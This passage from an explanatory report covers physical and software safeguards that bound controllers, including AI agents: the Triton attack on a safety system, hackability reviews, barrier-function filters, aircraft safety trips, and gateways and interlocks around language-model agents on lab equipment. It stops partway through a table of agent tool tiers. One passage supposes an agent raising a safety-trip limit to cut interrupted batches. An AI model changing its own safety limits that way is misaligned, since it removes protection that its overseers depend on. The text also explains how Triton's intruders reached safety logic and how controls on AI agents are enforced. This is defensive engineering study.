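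### Triton

The malware used against the Saudi plant, known as Triton or Trisis, was the first to target a safety instrumented system. E&E News named the site as Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on the Red Sea, and reported that a badly configured firewall had let the intruders into its corporate computers. The intruders were on the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022).

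Two lapses at the plant helped the attackers. The owner had connected the safety system to the operations network, and someone had left the safety controller's physical key in the "program" position. When the key is in the "run" position, the controller does not accept changes to its program. Dragos says the "run" position would have made manipulation much less likely, and the industry analysts in Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* think that it alone could very likely have prevented the attack.

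The intruders used the malware in June 2017 and again in August, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to the E&E News story quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*.

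Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports that investigators found the safety controllers shut the plant down because the program code on their redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI attributes this failure to bugs in the malware. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the safety system's main support provider did not at first recognise an attack, and the plant's owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures. The intruders later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

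The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment, which no court has tested, that accuses one of the institute's employees of deploying the malware. The indictment also alleges that he and others tried and failed to break into a US company that ran similar refineries.

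According to Dragos, a breach of a safety system's security does not endanger anyone as long as the system still performs its function and fails safe. The Triconex controllers did fail safe, but only because the intruders made an error, so the shutdown is weak evidence that the controllers would have stopped a more careful attack. An executive at the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, told Automation World that without the shutdown the malware could have stayed in the system for years.

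In December 2017, Schneider Electric and Dragos said that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the controller. The FBI and Jeffries et al. later described a vulnerability in certain versions, which Schneider Electric fixed in June 2018. Older controllers were still in use in 2022. The plant's two lapses were serious with or without this vulnerability, because they gave outsiders a path to the safety logic and permission to change it.

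### Separating the safety network

Connecting a safety system to the control network lets the two share wiring and support staff, and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. According to Chemical Processing, standards such as IEC 61511 allowed a shared network at the time of the attack. HSE's advice to compare the trip's thermometer with the control system's also requires some exchange of data.

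A one-way link keeps most of these advantages, and the FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks with such a link. Dragos describes a less strict design in which a firewall allows only requests to read data. An engineer then has to walk to the safety system's own workstation to change its program, but such changes should be rare.

The FBI also advises owners to lock the controllers in cabinets, audit the keys and show operators an alarm whenever a key is in the program position. Owners cannot rely on a programmable trip without these security measures.

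### Safeguards that cannot be reprogrammed

Some safeguards still work after every security control has failed. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) lists several that the process industry already uses. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes the spring's force. A mechanical overspeed trip uses the force of a machine's rotation to release a latch. A check valve closes when the flow reverses. A current monitor relay opens a contact when the electrical signal from an instrument crosses a set value.

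Marszal also lists devices that monitor motors, but some modern versions contain networked processors, so the owner has to check the model. Mechanical stops, such as a steel block that can keep a robot arm from swinging over a walkway, belong in the same group.

Someone with a spanner can still defeat these devices, and a relief valve can corrode or clog, but an intruder on the network cannot change the force of a spring. Jeffries and colleagues add that extra physical barriers can let an owner keep a plant running while specialists restore a compromised safety system.

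Lampe and Gold describe three ways to use physical devices in a control loop. The examples for the tank are added here.

| Method | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Replace digital logic with a physical mechanism | A mechanical thermostat controls the heater instead of the PLC. |
| Add a physical mechanism alongside the digital logic | The heater runs only if the PLC commands it and the float switch is closed. |
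| Add a physical boundary outside the digital limits | A relief valve opens at a pressure above the normal range. |

Replacing the PLC would leave the agent with nothing to control, so the other two methods suit the tank better.

Some safeguards that engineers add for security are algorithmic rather than physical. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which summarizes a database of engineered controls, includes controls that work "at the physical and algorithmic levels". A PLC program that rejects implausible readings is an algorithmic control. Lampe and Gold note that such logic can resist false inputs but remains vulnerable to an attack on the logic itself.

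### Consequence-driven engineering

An owner still has to decide where physical safeguards are worth installing. Idaho National Laboratory began developing consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for this purpose in 2016. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) start by assuming that an intruder already has access to the system, including all credentials, and the knowledge and equipment to misuse it.

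In the first phase, security specialists and engineers list the physical events that would do the organisation unacceptable harm. They consider events known from human error, engineering failures and natural disasters, then remove any that nobody could cause by digital means. They score the rest from 0 to 5 on criteria such as safety, cost, duration and how widely the vulnerable technology is used. The method ranks events by their consequences and largely ignores an attacker's intent, which is hard to estimate.

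In the second phase, the team maps the systems behind each of the worst events and looks for "unverified trust", meaning anything the organisation relies on without checking. In the third, the team examines how an attacker might cause the event. In the fourth, it looks for ways to make the event impossible to cause by digital means, which Freeman and colleagues call protections. Where that is impractical, the team uses mitigations, which help the owner detect an attack, contain it or recover from it.

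One example of a protection is a float switch in a tank that a PLC-controlled pump could overfill. The switch is separate from the PLC and physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid gets too high, so an intruder who controls the PLC cannot cause an overflow by digital means alone. An alarm for suspicious network traffic would only be a mitigation, because it leaves the overflow possible.

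By July 2025 the laboratory had carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with US utilities and defence sites, according to its own article, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025). In one, a team studied thousands of miles of gas pipelines and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. The case shows that the method can focus effort, but the number of engagements measures how widely it is used rather than how much harm it has prevented.

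### The security review of hazard studies

Marszal's method starts from the plant's existing hazard study. In a common type of study, a team divides the plant into sections and considers deviations such as high pressure or reverse flow in each. For every deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and safeguards.

Hazard analyses usually treat failures as random. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* that analysts often discard scenarios that require several independent failures because the combined probability is so low. That reasoning does not hold when an intruder can disable several safeguards at once.

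The security review goes through the study again, one scenario at a time. The team first considers whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause the event. If so, it checks whether that person could also disable every safeguard. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the scenario is hackable if

*c* · *s*₁ · *s*₂ · … · *s*ₙ = 1

where *c* stands for the cause and each *s* for a safeguard. A single zero is enough for the team to move on. Marszal counts control loops, safety instrumented functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, because all of them generally rely on computers.

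The table applies the review to the tank, fitted with a relief valve and a hardwired float switch.

| Hazard | Hackable cause? | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts after a setpoint of 180 °C | Yes | Limit in the PLC, trip, relief valve | Not hackable, because of the relief valve |
| Heater burns out in an almost empty tank | Yes | Float switch | Not hackable |
| Runaway reaction after the stirrer stops | Yes | Alarm, inhibitor injected by the safety PLC | Hackable |
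| Operator pours in the wrong ingredient by hand | No | Second person checks the label | Not hackable |

The team assigns each hackable scenario one of four security levels, based on how bad the consequences would be. Each part of the control system involved must then meet the highest level assigned to any of its scenarios. If that level is too hard to reach, the team can recommend a safeguard that cannot be hacked.

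Marszal illustrates the choice with a chemical reactor that needs cool hydrogen between its catalyst beds. If the hydrogen valve closes, the reaction can run away until the vessel and pipes melt. Two alarms and a safety function protect against this, and all three are hackable. In one version, a fire might kill one person, so the plant needs level 2, which it can reach with familiar security measures. In the other, a toxic cloud might kill several people outside the plant, so it needs level 4, which few plants could reach without expensive changes.

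Neither a relief valve nor a stronger vessel can stop this reaction, because the temperature has no upper limit. Marszal's solution is an analog copy of the safety function. A second temperature sensor sends a current to a relay, which cuts power to the shutdown valve when the current passes a set value. The valve then closes, even if an intruder has frozen the digital safety system.

The copy of the safety function protects better against intruders than against ordinary faults. Its sensor sits in the same protective tube as the original's, and it closes the same valve. If that valve sticks open, both the copy and the original fail.

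The test also does not account for how reliable the remaining safeguard is. A relief valve that is tested yearly and fails on one demand in a hundred develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years. If an intruder had permanently disabled the tank's trip and an agent kept overheating the tank, it would burst about once in 50 years, compared with the earlier estimate of about once in 5,700 years with the trip also working.

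The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes the same search for scenarios in which the cause and all the barriers can be hacked. It also mentions a worksheet from NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, for assessing the security of safety systems.

### Cost, false trips and gaps

Marszal calls these safeguards common and inexpensive, and says one of them can protect a plant against "virtually any conceivable cyberattack", but plant owners have reasons to doubt this. Lampe and Gold concede that engineered controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for one situation. Freeman and colleagues warn that any design change can add risks, and recommend a thorough cost-benefit analysis first.

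False trips add to the cost of extra safety devices. If a site with 20 tanks installs three extra devices on each, and each device causes one false trip every 20 years, the site will have three more unplanned shutdowns a year.

Simple hardware also lacks the self-diagnostics of a safety PLC. If the tank's trip had the same overall failure rate but no self-diagnostics, it would fail on about one demand in 23 instead of one in 114. Adding a relay or valve to the safety PLC is therefore usually better than replacing the PLC.

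Some hazards have no simple mechanical safeguard. A steel block can limit where a robot arm goes, but it cannot detect a person standing within the arm's reach. Light curtains and distance sensors can, but they need logic to interpret their signals. A spring or float also cannot detect that an ingredient is the wrong one.

These objections are strong against adding hardware everywhere, but neither method recommends that. The security review adds hardware only where an intruder could disable every other safeguard against a severe scenario, and consequence-driven engineering concentrates on the few worst events. For a large tank, one relief valve may well cost less than years of maintaining the highest security level. Robots have fewer hardware options, so protecting their safety controllers from unauthorised changes matters more.

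### An agent with engineering access

A trip does not bound an agent that can change the trip's limit. The limit becomes another setpoint, and the agent could raise it from 120 to 200 °C as easily as it raises the tank's temperature from 80 to 82. It could do this without any harmful aim. For example, if an operator asks it to reduce interrupted batches, it might find that the trip caused most of the interruptions and raise the limit.

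Freeman and colleagues' starting assumption fits an agent well, because the owner gives the agent credentials that an intruder would have to steal. Dragos considers it harder to cause physical damage through a safety system than to cause a shutdown, because damage requires detailed knowledge of the process, which an attacker probably can't get over the network alone. An agent that runs the plant may already have much of that knowledge from manuals, drawings and live readings. It usually has no reason to cause damage, but a lack of credentials or process knowledge would not stop it from making a harmful change.

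Engineering access may be indirect. An agent with no account on the safety PLC might still be able to operate the workstation that programs it. It might also draft changes to the safety program for an engineer to load. Then only the engineer's review can stop the agent's mistake from affecting the trip, and a reviewer who has approved a hundred correct drafts may read the next one less carefully.

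Letting an agent read from a safety trip is much less risky than letting it write to one. The agent can receive the trip's temperature reading over a one-way link and use it to spot a faulty thermometer without being able to change anything. Turning the trip's key to the run position adds a barrier that the agent's software cannot remove, but staff may leave the key in the program position, as they did at the Saudi plant.

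If the agent has engineering access, the owner should not count the trip as protection against the agent's errors. The float switch and the relief valve still count, because the agent cannot rewire the switch or loosen the valve's spring.

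## Filters that check an AI controller's commands

The tank's 95 °C limit doesn't depend on how full the tank is, and the float switch acts only when the tank is almost empty. A command filter is more general because it uses the machine's current state to calculate which commands are safe.

### The Simplex design

In a Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller runs the machine, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. A monitor checks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes over. Engineers originally used the design to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks. Nobody has to prove that the neural network is safe, because the safety case depends on the monitor, the rule and the backup.

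For the tank, the agent is the untrusted controller, and the backup could be a few lines of code that switch the heater off. This backup would never finish a batch, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the two controllers need not do the same job. A second copy of the agent would be a poor backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns, duplicate systems can share design faults, which are common in learned software.

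The switching rule has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still prevent the harm. Suppose the filter must keep the liquid below 110 °C so that it never reaches the 120 °C trip. The monitor checks once a minute, and the heater's hot metal releases another 1,000 kilojoules after the power goes off. In a full tank, a minute at full power and this stored heat warm the liquid by about 1 °C, so the agent can stay in control up to 109 °C. In a tank drained to 100 kg, they warm it by 9.5 °C, so the backup has to take over at 100.5 °C instead.

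For faster machines, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup is certain to bring the machine back to normal. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They also tested a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Equations that cover every danger a rover might meet are hard to write, so they used a simpler envelope of permitted states, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. In both cases, the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network.

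A monitor can also predict the states the machine might reach next, but this takes a lot of computing power. Rules worked out in advance need less. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the rules' guarantees depend on the accuracy of the calculations behind them, and the rules can become too restrictive.

Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network under Linux and put the monitor and backup in a separate virtual machine with its own operating system. A crash or an intruder on the Linux side should not affect the backup, which can also take over if the network's output comes too late. But both sides run on the same chip, so a hardware fault could disable both.

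Repeatedly switching control away from the agent and back can itself make a machine unstable. If the agent regained control of the tank at 108 °C, it might push the temperature straight back to the limit. The rule could instead return control only after the liquid has cooled to 95 °C.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch takes all control away from the AI. A filter based on a control barrier function makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. Its designer first writes a function *h*(*x*) that measures the safety margin when the machine is in state *x*. The safe set contains every state in which *h* is zero or more. A command *u* is acceptable if the margin does not shrink too fast:

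d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. A simple choice is α(*h*) = γ · *h*, which lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and not at all when it is used up. A machine that starts in the safe set then stays there. If the AI's command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the acceptable command closest to it, the one that minimises

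‖*u* − *u*AI‖²

The margin has to account for speed as well as position. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft at the minimum permitted separation. If one is closing on the other too fast to slow down in time, they will collide even though they have not yet broken any rule about distance.

### A braking example

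A mobile robot that travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2 · *a*)

At 2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance *d* is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres. The margin *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus *d*.

Suppose the AI keeps commanding 2 metres a second towards the obstacle. At 3 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 1.6 metres, and the filter passes the command unchanged. At 1.4 metres, the margin is zero, and the filter replaces the command with full braking. The robot rolls 0.4 metres during the delay, brakes over the last metre and stops just as it reaches the obstacle. A real filter would add an allowance for error.

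A Simplex switch could wait until 1.4 metres and then brake fully, whereas a barrier filter starts braking earlier and more gently. When the robot brakes at a rate *b*, the margin shrinks at *v* · (1 − *b*/*a*). With γ set to 2 per second, the filter acts as follows on a robot travelling at 2 metres a second when it reaches each distance.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin | Fastest permitted shrinkage | Filter's response |
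|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.6 m | 3.2 m/s | Passes the command |
| 2.4 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | Passes the command, but only just |
| 1.9 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | Brakes at 1 m/s² |
| 1.4 m | 0 | 0 | Brakes at 2 m/s² |

The robot's permitted speed depends on its distance from the obstacle. At 3 metres it could travel at up to 3.1 metres a second and still stop in time, and at half a metre, up to 1.1 metres a second. A fixed speed limit that was safe at half a metre would also slow the robot when it was farther away.

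### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that the robot stays in the safe set depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's state and an accurate model of the robot. If the distance sensor reads 30 cm too far, the state estimate is wrong, so the filter starts to brake too late and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres a second. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 metres per second squared, instead of the 2 in the model, the robot hits it at 1 metre a second.

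The machine must also be physically able to make the correction. If a box falls from a shelf 1 metre in front of the robot, stopping in time would take a deceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared, which its brakes cannot deliver. No filter can prevent this collision, because the robot is already outside the safe set. Two limits can also conflict, for instance when the robot must stop for an obstacle but a vehicle is about to hit it from behind. The designer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

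Finally, the designer must be able to define the danger as a set of states. This is easy for a wall, a maximum speed or the edge of a test range, but much harder for a spill, a fire or a poisoning.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a switching filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may faint or become disoriented in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, though the pilot can override it.

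The height this takes has the same two parts as the robot's braking distance:

height = *v* · sin θ · *t* + *v*² · (1 − cos θ) / ((*n* − 1) · *g*)

where θ is the angle of the dive, *t* the time needed to react and roll level, *n* the strength of the pull in g, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, with *t* at one second, this gives roughly 340 metres. The figures for the dive are illustrative, and the real system uses a more detailed model.

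The system is designed to activate at the last moment. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low deliberately, and they might well switch the system off if it kept pulling the aircraft up unnecessarily.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which it says operates on more than 600 F-16s, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of those pilots, a student, lost consciousness over Arizona and came round when the aircraft was already recovering. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and says the system can prevent 98 percent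 of pilot deaths from such crashes.

Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither reports how many times it pulled up unnecessarily or how many crashes it failed to prevent. The saves are still strong evidence that a filter can work in daily use, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has little other chance of surviving. But the conditions are favourable, because the ground does not move and engineers have mapped it in advance. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

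### AI-flown tests of the X-62A

In late 2022, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA let AI fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. By September 2023, the AI was flying mock dogfights against a human pilot. The Air Current describes the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, said the trips made it possible to hand the aircraft to "completely unproven robots" and still class every flight as low risk.

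The trips limit experiments to a smaller range of flight than the aircraft can handle. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this leaves the safety pilot room to recover if a test crosses a boundary.

The AI software changed often during the programme. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The engineers did not change the safety trips, so they did not have to prove again after each software change that the trips protected the aircraft.

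Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes the programme's manager as saying that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights leading up to the dogfights, but this does not show how often the automatic trips acted. The AI had learned to fight in simulations with no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added such a rule before the live flights.

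Even an alert safety pilot would have had little time to react in the dogfights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

A smoother filter has also flown on the X-62A, with a human at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight:

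*u* = (1 − λ) · *u*pilot + λ · *u*backup

λ is zero when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot has full control. It rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. To find the margin, the computer repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state is safe if the simulated flight stays within every limit and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain. This method accounts for the limited power of the aircraft's controls. It also avoids mapping the whole safe set in advance, which is impractical for a system as complex as an aircraft.

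In all 14 tests over five flights, the filter enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. If the tests were a random sample of flying, 14 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The tests are better evidence than that figure suggests, because the pilot chose difficult cases.

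Singletary and colleagues also designed the system for AI pilots, but the flight tests did not include one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulated the X-62A with a barrier filter around a neural network trained by trial and error.

### Filters around language models

A flight filter may check many commands a second, but a language model can take seconds to produce one. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) therefore recommends using the model as a slow supervisor. The model chooses goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable and a filter checks the model's output.

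Du and Chan treat a model's mistake as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. If the fast controller can cope with disturbances and the mistakes have a bounded size, the machine stays within a certain distance of its intended behaviour. They call this a design template rather than a theorem because each system has to meet the assumptions for itself. The tank's agent does not meet them on its own, since it confused Fahrenheit and Celsius and put the setpoint 98 degrees too high, and another mistake could be larger. The fixed range of 20 to 95 °C limits how large the mistakes can be. According to the survey, the field's main open problem is a widespread lack of formal stability proofs.

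Vyas and Mercangöz used a laboratory heater to try a design in which separate software checks each of a language model's proposals. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies that design to plants that have to recover from a fault.

The tutorial compares two kinds of check. A symbolic check confirms, for example, that a valve exists and that the plant can move from its present operating mode to the proposed one. It takes almost no time, but it doesn't account for how the process behaves over time. A simulation can show that a reactor will never reach a proposed temperature because its cooling is already at full power. Simulation takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts. When either check rejects a command, the model receives the reason. The tutorial provides two simulated plants for testing such designs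 but does not give performance results.

Retries also make it more likely that the check will accept an unsafe proposal. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe proposals. If the model makes ten unsafe proposals and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is almost 10 percent. Limiting retries therefore matters for safety as well as speed.

### Filters on robot arms

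A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly produces a robot's movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to such a model without retraining it. Another AI model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. The software then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, and the filter adjusts the hand's movement to keep the two apart. Computing the adjustment takes about a third of a millisecond.

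Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the software has picked the right object and each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. The second condition can fail because their processing discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements, and some of those points may belong to the object.

The assumptions did not always hold in the simulations. In 1,600 runs with household objects as obstacles, the filter raised the share without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 percent when the hand could move but not rotate, and from 17.1 to 68.9 percent when it could also rotate. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to obstacles that the software misidentified, misplaced or measured as too small. The rest of the arm also hit things sometimes, because the filter constrained only the hand.

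In tasks without rotation, the robot also succeeded more often with the filter, 68.1 percent of the time instead of 50.9, partly because it no longer knocked objects into its path. But on the longest tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent because the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, and the model could not recover. Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a real arm in two tasks, and present the results in a video rather than as numbers.

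Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the same problem on a real Franka arm with two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. They put an obstacle in the direct path in every run. Every run without a filter ended in a collision, but none did with a filter based on Hu and colleagues' method, including 240 runs with obstacles like those present during training. The results may be better than in simulation because the scenes were simpler, with one obstacle in most tests.

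The robot sometimes avoided the obstacle but did not complete its task. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which it completed the task. Each version learned from 200 human demonstrations, but only the demonstrations for the last two versions included varied routes.

| Model and task | No filter (always collided) | Filter, direct routes | Filter, varied routes | Filter, routes around obstacles |
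|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, close a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The broader training also matters for safety, because an owner whose robot fails 19 times in 20 has a strong reason to switch the filter off. But the training cannot replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from π0.5 after this training, 20 to 35 percent of runs with familiar obstacles ended in a collision, as did 50 to 65 percent of runs with unfamiliar ones.

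### Hazards that depend on meaning

A filter can stop a robot arm from hitting a person and still let it hand that person a cup of bleach, because the arm never comes too close or moves too fast. The danger comes from what the cup contains and what the person will do with it, and the filter's ellipsoids represent neither.

Researchers have tried to add such meaning by having a language model write some of the limits. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a three-dimensional map of a scene with a label on each object. They then asked GPT-4o which positions relative to each object, such as above, below or around it, would be unsafe for the robot's load. If the robot held a cup of water near a laptop, the system marked the region above the laptop as forbidden, and a barrier filter kept the robot's hand out of it. If the robot held a dry sponge instead,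 it could cross the same region.

The model could also specify caution near an object, which made the filter slow the hand earlier, or specify that the load should stay upright. The filter only penalized tilting in its calculation, so the load could still tilt.

On a test set of more than 50 limits written by people, GPT-4o found 99 percent of the correct limits when the researchers asked about them one at a time. Only 60 percent of the limits it proposed were correct, and the rest restricted the robot unnecessarily. It did much worse when asked for all the limits at once, finding 78 percent of the correct ones, with only 29 percent of its proposals correct. The better figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers reworded the final prompt until the accuracy satisfied them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

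In hardware tests, people steered the arm by remote control with different loads. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke a limit 59 percent of the time without a filter and 42 percent with one that considered only shapes. With the full filter, it broke no limits in any of the 40 runs. This result covers only the limits the filter had, so if GPT-4o had missed a danger, any resulting harm would not have been counted. In a kitchen, the filter also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised can on a stove.

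Some dangers are hard to describe even as a forbidden region. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that learns the safety margin from data instead. In one hardware test, a robot had to handle an open bag without spilling its contents. Without a filter, it always lifted the bag and spilled them. With a switching filter, it lifted the bag least, but the filter also allowed little movement along the table. A smoother barrier filter is meant to ease this restriction. However, a learned margin can be wrong in situations unlike its training data, so it provides less certainty than a formula.

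A person can also state the limit in words. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), simulated robots get instructions not to touch certain objects while moving a block or wiping up dirt, or to stack blocks in a certain order. The designer doesn't have to write a new formula for each task, but somebody still has to think of the danger and mention it.

None of these methods would reliably catch the bleach. A camera cannot distinguish bleach from water in a plain cup, and a language model that receives the label "cup of water" will write limits for water. A better model would not help unless it had better information, such as a scan of the bottle the liquid came from.

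Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover everything, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose one check that compares the plan with the user's wishes and the rules, a second that determines whether the robot is approved for its surroundings, and a third that examines the motion itself. Barrier functions are part of the third check. If each check fails on at most 1 percent of tasks, all three hold on at least 97 percent, whether or not the failures are related. The position paper does not test the design.

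Its main example is a care robot that visits patients and brings them water if they need it. Even if the plan follows the caregiver's wishes, the robot is allowed in the room and the path is clear, the robot could still pick up a bottle of bleach instead of water. To prevent this, someone would have to add a check of the bottle's contents or keep the bleach in a locked cupboard that the robot cannot open.

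## How language-model agents are bounded on real equipment, and what the rules ask

By 2026, language-model agents were running scientific instruments and parts of industrial plants. The people in charge of the equipment mostly bounded the agents with familiar safeguards, such as access limits, fixed ranges and interlocks, placed where the agents could not change them. Published accounts of three installations describe how this works, and two include counts of what the safeguards stopped and what they missed.

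### X-ray instruments at Argonne

At a beamline, or X-ray experiment station, at Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source, a user asked an agent for a detailed scan around the centre of an interface visible in an overview image. The agent found the interface, fitted a line to it, calculated the coordinates of its centre and sent a single scan command. Du and colleagues recommend building tools at this level, where the agent chooses a scan and a position, and fixed program code moves the motors, opens the shutters and collects the data.

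The proposed rules set physical limits, outside the agent's control, on how far parts may travel, their speed and acceleration, the length of an exposure and the number of commands. They also forbid dangerous combinations of instrument states and tie the shutters and detectors to interlocks.

According to Du and colleagues, the most robust place to separate reading from writing is a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named set of channels and write only to those its task requires. Neither rewriting the agent's code nor running a script that opens its own connection lifts the restriction. Because the gateway only enforces least privilege, limits and interlocks still have to check whether a permitted command is safe at that moment.

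A software lock gives an agent exclusive control of an instrument, though an operator can override it. The lock should record who holds it and which equipment it covers, and it should expire safely if the holder crashes. It works best as close to the instrument as possible, at a point that agents, operators' screens and scripts all share.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard. One of the facility's tool servers, BAIT MCP, deliberately has no approval step and moves hardware as soon as an agent calls it. Its designers leave approval to the software that runs the agent, because the operator works there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an agent program without an approval step will move hardware without review. Beamline staff who combine the server with an agent program therefore have to check that one of them requires human approval.

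The accelerator that feeds the beamlines is harder to divide. It has a single control system with a few million channels, and a mistake there could affect every experiment. Agents mostly read from it. Where they may write, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. So far, the facility allows agents to act on the accelerator only through well-defined measurement procedures. The software does not yet settle conflicts between two agents that try to use the same equipment. Du and colleagues expect this to matter more as agents gain autonomy.

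Their paper is advice from people who run the facility, and some of what they propose does not exist yet. It includes no count of refused commands or agent errors, so it is better evidence of which safeguards engineers find workable than of how often those safeguards are needed.

### A sputtering machine at the ZJU-UIUC Institute

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept a much more detailed record in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*. At the ZJU-UIUC Institute in Haining, China, an agent ran a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off blocks of material and lets them settle on a surface as a thin film. The agent had to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. It wrote a recipe (a program that lists the machine's steps), and the control software carried it out.

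The agent reached the machine through 17 tools in three access tiers. Each tier includes the tools of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Tools added | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspect the machine, its alarms and its logs |
| Recipe | 4 | Check, upload, start or abort a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Command a device directly |

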